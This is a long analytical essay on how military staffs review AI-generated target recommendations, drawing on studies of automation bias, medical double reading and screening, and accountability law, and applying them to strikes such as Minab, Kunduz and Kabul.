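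The method also takes a lot of time. In one Norwegian survey, double reading of a third of all scans took an estimated 20 to 25 percent of working hours. Somebody must then settle the disagreements, most of which turn out not to matter. In a study of 512 trauma scans, where the second reader did know the first report, the two disagreed on 30 percent of scans, but patient care changed in only 2.3 percent. A cheaper way to settle disagreements is to ask a third person who doesn't know what the dispute is about. In a comparison of methods for chest X-rays, this cut errors by 37 percent and raised the cost of each correct reading by 19 percent.

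Blinding has an extra weakness on a targeting staff. An analyst who receives 40 sets of coordinates knows that all 40 come from a target list, so even if every description is hidden, the analyst knows the software judged each place to be a target. The analyst is blind only if the list also contains places that nobody wants to strike.

### Giving reviewers different sources

A reviewer who consults evidence outside the target database can find errors that the database doesn't show, and this can help even when the outside evidence is worse. Under the earlier assumptions, one reviewer misses 44 percent of bad pairings, and two reviewers using the same sources together miss 32.8 percent. If the second reviewer instead uses a poorer source that exposes only half of all bad pairings, and still overlooks a fifth of those, that reviewer misses 60 percent when working alone. Together, however, the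 two reviewers miss only 26.4 percent, provided that what one source hides is unrelated to what the other hides. No number of reviewers using the original sources could get below 30 percent.

The Minab case supports the principle but also shows how it can fail. The analyst who noticed the school in 2019 was looking at images, not the database entry, but then recorded the finding where it had no effect. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. Some targeting experts would like software to compare each target with a public service such as Google Maps and pass anomalies to a person. That check would have had a fair chance of catching the error at Minab, because the school was in public listings. It would help less with a clinic that opened in a war zone last year, which public listings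 may not yet include.

Outside evidence also has risks. An enemy who knows that the staff consults public maps can label a command post as a school. Searching for an address on a public website might reveal what the staff is planning to hit, so they would have to check against a stored copy of the map, which goes out of date.

People are the scarcest resource. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and in 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting posts. Vetting by outside agencies is optional. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it for the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether Central Command requested it for the school.

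A reviewer who knows something the others don't must also speak up. "Hidden profile" experiments test this by splitting the information needed for the right decision among the members of a group. Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled these studies and found that such groups were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Having reviewers write their own evidence in a field the commander must read is probably safer than relying on a meeting.

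### One named owner for each check

Under this arrangement, one person answers each question about a pairing, signs the answer by name, and later learns how often their answers were right, with no colleague to rely on. Working with the operator of a British nuclear site, Watson and Sides found that staff treated two-person checks as routine and believed somebody else would spot any errors. There were also widespread differences in what staff thought each type of check required. Signing a specific statement, such as "I looked at an image from last month and this is a workshop", avoids the same ambiguity in signing "reviewed".

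Individual feedback restored full effort in Cymek's chemical plant experiments. Similarly, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students working with a fallible aid made fewer omission and commission errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The benefit depends on what people must answer for, so a staff that praised its reviewers for speed would probably not get it.

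Naming an owner for each check takes little effort, but scoring that person's decisions takes much more, because somebody must find out what each building really was. Scoring could also make reviewers defensive. An analyst who will be blamed for a struck clinic but never for a delayed strike has a strong incentive to hold back any target that looks slightly odd. A check with a single owner also has no backup when that person is tired.

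### Planting known faults

Airports score baggage screeners using threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener stops the bag, a message explains that the threat was fictional, and the computer records a hit. Otherwise, a message reports a miss. Screeners therefore get quick feedback about a danger most of them never encounter, and they see threats more often than they would from real passengers alone.

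How often errors appear matters because people are more likely to miss rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same images in a session where half of the cases were cancers.

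Neither study planted faults to improve anyone's work, but Wolfe's group later tested something similar. Volunteers who regularly had short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback kept finding more targets when they became rare again. The group also found that rarity mostly changes how willing people are to report something, not how well they can see it. Planted faults should therefore produce more false alarms as well as more catches, so a targeting staff would hold back more sound pairings.

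Public evidence from airports is thin, partly because governments keep screeners' hit rates secret. In 2015, after American checkpoints had projected fictional threats onto X-ray images for more than a decade, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried fake weapons or explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The tests show that screeners can practice on one kind of threat every day while others get through. They don't show that the projected images were useless, because they covered body scans and searches as well as X-rays.

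Planted faults would also let a staff estimate how many real faults its reviewers miss, a figure that military accounts of review lack. Suppose a staff plants 20 outdated entries over several weeks, and its reviewers catch 15 of them along with six real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers are catching three quarters, so there were about eight real faults and they missed about two. Software engineers have estimated undiscovered bugs this way since the 1970s. Judging individual reviewers would take more planted entries, because a reviewer who truly catches 80 percent of faults will score between 13 and 19 out of 20 about 95 percent of the time, too wide a range to tell a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

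The worst possible failure is a planted fault that gets through review and becomes an order. An airport screener who misses a fictional bomb endangers nobody, but a fictional target has real coordinates that could be struck. The staff would therefore have to plant faults only at a stage when no weapon is assigned to the plan.

### Assigning someone to object

On August 29, 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had followed an aid worker's Toyota for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bomb attack. The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed poor communication and confirmation bias (interpreting new evidence as support for what one already believes). A child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended placing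 a red team beside the strike cell to question its conclusions.

Experiments suggest that an assigned objector helps less than a sincere one. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found that groups whose members really disagreed searched for information in a less one-sided way than groups whose members agreed. An assigned devil's advocate also helped, but less. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people who sincerely held a minority view stimulated more original thinking than people playing the part, whose colleagues can tell they don't mean it.

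A language model can play devil's advocate more cheaply than a person. Chiang, Lu, Li and Yin (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups a model that generated arguments against either another AI's recommendation or the group's majority view. They found some evidence that arguments against the recommendation helped groups rely on the recommending AI more appropriately, and the groups did not find the work much more demanding. This was a single, low-stakes experiment.

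One contributor to War on the Rocks, a website about defense, proposes a military version, a "live red team" of AI that continuously tests targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria, but gives no test results. It might help judge whether a lawful strike is also wise, a question British doctrine assigns to a policy adviser. It would not help with pairing 23, because striking an army workshop satisfies all three kinds of criteria. An objector has to challenge the facts in the folder as well as the reasoning built on them, and needs other evidence to do so.

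A human red team needs at least one experienced officer per shift, and arguing takes time from everyone else. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves. The team will also soon ignore an objector who challenges all 40 pairings, since 39 of the challenges are wrong. Israeli military intelligence has kept a unit to argue against its own assessments since the surprise attack of 1973, but the attack of October 2023 still surprised it. That failure shows that an organization can employ dissenters without acting on what they write, though the unit may have prevented other failures in the meantime.

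### A second algorithm

Breast screening provides the best evidence about software that checks other reviewers. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, and several large studies have tested AI in that process. ScreenTrustCAD (Dembrower et al., 2023), a Swedish study, compared two radiologists with one radiologist plus AI on the same women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed German screening centers where radiologists could choose to use AI. In MASAI (Hernström et al., 2025), a randomized Swedish trial, software sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two.

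| Study | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | With two radiologists and no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembrower and colleagues | 55,581 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | about 463,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Hernström and colleagues | about 106,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

In MASAI, radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings with AI, and false alarms barely rose, from 1.4 to 1.5 percent of women. Finding more cancers could still mean finding harmless ones, so the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The uncertainty ranged from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial shows that AI did not make screening much worse but leaves open whether it reduced missed cancers.

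A targeting staff could copy an arrangement from the German study. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, a warning appeared, but only after the radiologist had recorded the judgment. These warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had labeled normal. The comparison between groups is weaker than in a randomized trial because the radiologists decided when to use AI, but these two counts show that radiologists and software each caught cancers the other missed.

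The order in which reviewers see an AI's suggestion and form their own judgment matters. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists an AI's suggestion along with each image and made some suggestions wrong on purpose. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

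Software is a useful second reader partly because it makes different mistakes than people do. In the chest-scan study where two radiologists found 67 percent of the nodules, one radiologist plus detection software found 79 percent. The software caught about half of what the radiologist had missed, while a second radiologist caught little more than a quarter. However, the software raised more false alarms than any of the radiologists, and the study had only nine patients.

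All these programs analyze the same image as the radiologist, which is acceptable in medicine because the tumor is usually in the image. For pairing 23, the target database does not include the clinic, so an algorithm that rechecks the database will confirm the target as a workshop every time.

The main uncertainty about the checks that Palantir reportedly added to Maven after Minab is what information they use. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that the new functions "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and for inconsistencies that people missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many or how often they raised false alarms. The wording suggests that they work on the same intelligence as the original recommendation. If that includes the image archive, they could detect ambulances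 outside a workshop. If it includes only the database and the folder, they could flag the age of an entry and little else. They would have missed the 2019 remark about the school unless someone had connected the tool that held it.

Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High* quotes Palantir's Shyam Sankar as saying in an October 2026 interview that the added AI "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". He also said that Bloomberg's reporting on Maven's role was wrong and that human error was the likely cause. His description implies a broader check than the unnamed source's, but neither identifies the data the added AI uses. A buyer should ask which sources the second algorithm reads that the first does not.

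Such a check is easy to run, but people must resolve the flags it raises. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of sound pairings, Maven's reported 1,000 recommendations an hour would produce about 50 false alarms an hour. Reviewers may also become less careful. Now that Maven reportedly flags some bad records, more staff may expect it to flag them all, as some at Central Command did before Minab.

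### Fewer signatures and a cap on volume

The last change removes reviewers who only repeat a question and limits how many pairings each remaining reviewer may judge in an hour. Sign-offs tend to accumulate, and Watson and Sides note that organizations often add a check as a knee-jerk reaction to an accident, without asking how the check could fail. At the nuclear site, superficial two-person checks also made operators take safety-critical checks in general less seriously, including the independent ones. If the same happens on a targeting staff, a superficial sign-off does harm even though it doesn't stop or delay anything.

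There is some evidence that working faster causes more misses. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) had radiologists read body scans at their normal pace and at twice that pace. The rate of major misses rose from 10 percent to almost 27 percent at the faster pace. Only five radiologists took part, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the increase is not surprising.

After press reports in 1987 about technicians who rushed through cervical smears, the US Congress tightened the rules for laboratories. One technician may now examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows a little under five minutes per slide. The limit is a maximum for good technicians, but a busy headquarters might treat a similar cap as a target.

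The War on the Rocks contributor calculates that 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. The figure assumes one decision at a time, around the clock, so it fits the commander better than the staff, who work in parallel. At ten minutes per target, checking once what each building is would take 167 hours for 1,000 targets, or 21 people working eight hours. At the Iran war's average of 340 targets a day, seven people could do it. Sankar says that one person can now do in four hours what used to take 50 people two weeks. He didn't say how many targets that covered, but if his claim is even roughly right, the software saves many times as much time as the check would take.

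Staffs can get around a cap by bundling ten buildings into one pairing, declaring the day an emergency, or letting the software select which proposals people see, which the War on the Rocks contributor calls a "triage trap". The rule for pairings over the cap matters as much as the number, because a cap protects a school only if unreviewed pairings wait. Before the Iran war, analysts had time to check only some of the targets, and the rest went ahead unchecked.

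### The 40 pairings again

The staff in the invented example could combine these changes as follows. The times and rates are again assumptions.

1. Two identity checkers split a list of 50 sites. Forty come from the plan, and ten are schools, clinics and similar places that the staff already knows. For each site, a checker gets coordinates, a recent image, an older image and a stored copy of a public map, but no description. The checker writes down what the site is and the date of the best evidence, at no more than six sites an hour.
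2. The software then compares each answer with the target database. It separately compares the two images for signs of change and shows its flags only after the checker has answered.
3. A mismatch or a flag stops the pairing. The intelligence analyst who maintains the entry can release it only by producing evidence newer than whatever contradicts it.
4. The weaponeer, the collateral damage analyst and the lawyer each answer their own question once. The top line of every pairing gives the checker's name, the source and its date.
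5. One officer picks the five pairings with the oldest or thinnest evidence and argues against them in front of the commander.
6. The commander decides, and nobody countersigns.

The ten known sites keep the checkers from assuming that every place on the list is a target. They also work as planted faults, since a checker who calls a known clinic a depot has made a measurable mistake. No weapon is ever assigned to them, so none of the sites can end up in an order.

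A checker now receives pairing 23 as a pair of coordinates. The checker sees ambulances in last month's image, writes "probably a clinic", and then learns that the database lists the site as a workshop. The analyst has nothing newer than the image and can't release the pairing.

The identity checks take 500 minutes, or a little over four hours for each checker. If the checkers wrongly doubt roughly three sound pairings and the software flags two more, the analyst has six to resolve, including pairing 23, at perhaps 20 minutes each. The objector spends another 100 minutes. That adds 12 hours of work but takes less than eight hours from start to finish, which fits into a 72-hour planning cycle. It is too slow for a missile launcher that will move within the hour, for which the staff could keep only the recent image and the named checker.

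Suppose the images and maps would expose 85 percent of bad pairings, the checker overlooks a fifth of those, and the software catches half of what the checker overlooks. Then 23.5 percent of bad pairings get through. In the original chain, where nobody opened the archive, pairing 23 always got through. Three people who did open it would have let 30.6 percent of bad pairings through under the earlier assumptions, so the improvement over that arrangement is modest. Of the 23.5 points, 15 come from faults that none of the new sources can show, so adding another identity checker would help much less than adding another kind of evidence.

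This design misses several kinds of error. If families have moved into the basement of a depot that still looks like a depot, the checker, the software and the database will all give the same wrong answer. They will also miss a clinic that opened after last month's image was taken. The design doesn't help when the targets are people, whose identity may rest on a phone number, because no image archive shows whether the phone has changed hands. It also can't catch a coordinate mistyped after the review or stop a commander from overruling a sound objection.

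The reviewers also see only what the software put on the list. If the software missed a missile launcher, all 40 pairings could pass every check without anyone being asked about the launcher.

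## Who answers for an error that several people approved?

In the redesigned review, the checker's name appears on the top line of each pairing. Before a strike, the name may make checkers look harder because they feel answerable for what is at the coordinates. After a bad strike, it gives an investigator someone to question. The first effect depends on feeling responsible and the second on being liable, and a person can be either without the other. A weaponeer whom no court would blame may feel terrible about a strike on a clinic, while an analyst may be liable for an entry that he signed in seconds and forgot. Laws and military discipline deal almost entirely with liability, and it is not obvious that they make anyone check more carefully.

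### Experiments on accountability

The students in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's 2000 experiment made fewer errors when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify their overall performance or their accuracy. The researchers attributed omission errors to lapses of attention, and commission errors partly to a failure to check and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgment. Expecting to explain oneself could plausibly help with all of these, since it is hard to justify following the computer when an accurate gauge was on the same screen.

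A 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave a less encouraging result. Imposing accountability on some of the pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to performance. When the researchers reexamined the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also stressed whether people perceived themselves as accountable.

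The pilots' result is weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that feeling accountable makes people check. Pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable, so being careful may explain both the feeling and the checking. The comparison was also unplanned, so the pattern may be due to chance. Still, the two studies are consistent if the students arrived with little sense of accountability, so that an instruction could create one, while the pilots' attitudes had formed over years of flying. Targeting staff are probably more like the pilots. If so, telling them that they are accountable will change little.

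Little other research covers this ground. Wilkins notes in an Arizona State University thesis that most accountability studies concern how people deal with each other, not with machines. The best-known review of that work, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in 1999, found that accountability makes people think harder only if they learn of it before they make up their minds and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who know the audience's view tend to drift toward it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. A captain meets neither condition if the colonel is known to want the strike and asks for a justification only after the verdict.

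Screen design may matter before any of this. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that accountability could erode if a computer system weakens its users' sense of moral agency. She argues this without measuring it, but the Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" is the sort of user she has in mind.

These studies all held individuals accountable for their own work, and none tested five people accountable for the same decision, as is usual in an approval chain.

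### Planners, commanders and lawyers under the law of war

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive harm.

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can include people other than the commander. An analyst who nominates pairing 23 and a weaponeer who matches it to a bomb could both count as planners. The article does not divide the duty among them or excuse one planner from checking because another has, but it leaves open how far each may rely on the others' work. A weaponeer could argue that, with 40 pairings to finish, it wasn't feasible to recheck what a building was, and that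 a properly run intelligence staff had already answered that question.

Some governments worried that the duty would fall on officers too junior to carry it out. Switzerland ratified the treaty with a reservation that applied the main precautions only to commanders at battalion level or above. It withdrew the reservation in 2005.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. It still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, which is included in the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. Under a July 2023 revision of the manual, commanders must also presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. For pairing 23, the six-year-old entry is such information, so the presumption helps only if somebody asks whether an entry that old still indicates a military objective.

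A failure to take precautions breaks the law, but it does not by itself make anyone a war criminal. Prosecutors usually have to show that a person meant to attack civilians, though some tribunals have accepted recklessness. An honest and reasonable belief that the clinic was a workshop would normally defeat the charge. The state whose forces dropped the bomb can still owe compensation.

Command responsibility doesn't close this gap. Under that doctrine, a superior answers for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. If everyone below the commander made an honest mistake, they committed no crime for the commander to answer for. The commander who approved pairing 23 would answer directly for that decision, and would plead the same mistake.

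Dereliction of duty, a lesser offense in American military law, fits better because it can rest on neglect. Prosecutors must show that an analyst had a duty to check the building's current use and neglected it, but not that the analyst suspected it was a clinic. The hard part is proving that the duty belonged to that person, which is another reason to have reviewers sign a specific statement.

Article 82 of the protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. Asking for a legal opinion is evidence of care, but it doesn't transfer the commander's decision to the lawyer. A lawyer who is told that the building is a workshop can give a correct opinion on pairing 23 and bear no legal blame for the clinic. A lawyer who knew about the ambulances and kept quiet would be in a much worse legal position.

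### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

Officials who defend the military's use of AI often cite its rule on human judgment. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it "a flexible term".

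The directive may not cover Maven. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems and expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it seems to leave out software that recommends targets and relies on another system for the launch. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that bring potential targets to an operator's attention or prioritize selected targets. Under that definition, a screen on which a user can both pick a target and order the strike starts to look like part of a weapon.

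Even if that argument succeeded, the directive would do little for pairing 23. A semi-autonomous weapon may strike only targets that an operator has selected, and here the commander selected the building. Much of the directive exists to prevent "unintended engagements", in which force hits something the commander did not mean to target, but the bomb in the invented plan would hit the building the commander chose.

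The Pentagon directive requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care, but it does not mention the analysts and lawyers who review a target beforehand. It also sets no number of reviewers for a strike, although most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and from three again before the forces may use them.

Just Security's July 2026 essay *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions classify AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. It also describes a harder case for command responsibility, in which a commander approves a drone swarm's attack on a particular tank formation, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts down individual tanks and breaks the law of war in doing so, nobody can say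 with confidence whether the commander who approved the original target package is responsible.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered the Pentagon to update the text within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian outlet RTVI. The memorandum also makes commanders "responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but that provision does not cover the choice of targets.

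Other texts are no more specific about who answers for an error. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NATO promises "clear human responsibility" in its principles, and Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", according to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army website. These phrases rule out blaming the machine, but they don't specify which of the five people who approved pairing 23 should answer for it.

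A draft international text came closer to regulating review itself. Government experts met in Geneva until September 4, 2026, to work on rules for autonomous weapons. Their draft would have required a person to verify a target selected by AI before a strike. American and Russian diplomats had that requirement removed near the end of the talks, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which also relays the Post's reporting. The text was only advisory, and the deleted requirement involved only one verifier.

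### A European rule that requires two people

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers for a different kind of machine judgment, remote biometric identification. This means recognizing people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

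The rule doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It also exempts police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology, where European or national law considers a second verification disproportionate. The duties for this class of system don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

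As with pairing 23, a person who checks a face match starts from the machine's answer, and a wrong photograph in the database would mislead both checkers equally. The word "separately" suggests that the two people should not decide together, but the article does not bar the second from knowing the first one's verdict. According to the act's preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications. The children's hospital also required independent checks and hardly ever got them. The European rule is still stricter than anything in Directive 3000.09, because an inspector could at least ask for two names and two log entries.

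### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Political theorists and scholars of technology have offered two accounts of where blame goes, and they seem to predict opposite results.

Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the outcome. Two common responses are to blame whoever is at the top, regardless of what that person did, and to blame everyone together, so that no individual is held responsible. Thompson rejected both and argued that each official should answer for what he or she did or failed to do, unless ignorance or compulsion excuses it.

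In his account, an official who could not have known about a particular mistake may still be at fault for ignoring signs that the organization tended to make mistakes of that kind. The commander who approved pairing 23 did not know about the clinic, but this ignorance is a weaker excuse if the commander knew that the database was full of old entries and that nobody outside the staff had vetted this one. Reviewers also cannot excuse themselves by saying that the others would have passed the pairing anyway, since each of them could say the same and no one would be held responsible.

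Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, has described almost the reverse danger. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built it. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

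A later case shows the pattern and its limits. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had little control over how the software classified the pedestrian, who was crossing the road with a bicycle. But police found that the driver had been streaming a television show, so she was partly to blame either way.

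After a single strike, an inquiry could run into the problem of many hands, excusing senior people by attributing their decisions to "process", and still make a crumple zone of a junior person by blaming them for an error they had little control over. The checker in the redesigned plan is an obvious candidate for that blame, because the checker signs the top line of every pairing but has no say over which 40 buildings the software proposes. The limit of six sites an hour and the power to stop a pairing protect the checker somewhat. If a staff removed both and still required the signature, the checker would become a crumple zone.

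### What followed Kunduz, Kabul and Minab

On October 3, 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a government building that the Taliban had seized. The aircrew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Their targeting system led them to an open field, so they picked the hospital, a nearby building that matched the description. The American commander on the ground, who could not see the target, authorized the attack. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram, where the staff had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates were on it.

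The table adds the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown for comparison, because it led to a trial.

| Event | Deaths | Known consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | 26 | An AWACS officer stood trial and won acquittal; the Air Force dropped charges against one F-15 pilot |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Discipline for 16 people, without criminal charges |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None |
| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | None announced by late September 2026 |

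Kunduz fits neither theory neatly. The 16 people disciplined included a general, members of the aircrew and Special Forces soldiers, so the inquiry did identify individuals, and not only in the crew that fired. The penalties ranged from removal from command to reprimands, counseling and retraining. Joseph Votel, who had just taken over Central Command, said the failures were not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Doctors Without Borders thought the penalties far too light and wanted an independent inquiry, which it never got.

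After the Kabul strike, no individual was held responsible, as Thompson feared. Lieutenant General Sami Said found no violation of law and left discipline to the commanders, and in December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation to punish nobody. That may have been fair to each person involved, since an analyst who misreads one clip of video during a long surveillance has made an ordinary mistake. The remedy was institutional rather than personal. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Biden administration responded to the strike by building up the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff, but Hegseth's cuts later removed most of that staff.

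Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible. By late September, the government still had not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump told Fox News on July 14 that he did not think anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there". Admiral Cooper, who ordered the inquiry and has promised Congress transparency, also leads the command that carried out the strike.

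United Nations investigators were the first to reach a conclusion, finding in September reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, which is nearly the wording of Article 57, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Their finding is not a court's verdict, and they did not have the Pentagon's files, but "beyond negligence" points to the recklessness that some tribunals accept. CNN's report that commanders knowingly approved strikes based on records marked as out of date is the kind of evidence that would matter in deciding whether they were reckless. Those commanders also have a weak claim to ignorance under Thompson's test.

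There are also hints of a crumple zone at Minab. Former officials blamed the analysts, and Palantir disclaimed responsibility for the data. Iran has threatened two American officers it accuses of ordering the attack. But as far as the public record shows, nobody in the chain has yet taken the blame, so Elish's prediction is still untested.

### Whether the prospect of blame makes reviewers look harder

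These outcomes give a reviewer little reason to fear liability, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one in 20 strikes on a wrong target leads to an inquiry, and one in four of those inquiries singles out a given reviewer. As before, one pairing in 40 is bad, and a reviewer who opens the archive misses a fifth of the bad ones. If nobody else would catch the error, skipping the archive for one pairing raises that reviewer's chance of blame by 1 in 4,000.

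If a supervisor picks two of the 40 pairings each day and asks the reviewer which image supports the answer, skipping a pairing carries a 1 in 20 chance of discovery, 200 times as high. An awkward conversation is a much milder penalty than a court-martial, but research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The question also comes the same day, when the reviewer can still remember the image. This resembles the student experiment, where people knew in advance that they would soon have to explain their accuracy.

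The calculation is based only on reviewers' concern for their careers. Most presumably care about the patients too, and for them a distant threat of punishment adds little to that motive.

Punishment can also make errors harder to find. The analysts who reviewed the Minab building after 2019 and left the database unchanged know best why they did so, but an analyst who expects a court-martial has good reason not to explain. The US Air Force deals with this by running two investigations after serious crashes. A safety investigation promises witnesses confidentiality and cannot be used as a basis for discipline, which helps crews who fly the same aircraft get the lessons sooner. A separate accident investigation gathers evidence for legal use and public release, giving families an account they can use in court.

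The inquiry into Minab, whose interviews only a handful of officers could read, had to serve both purposes.
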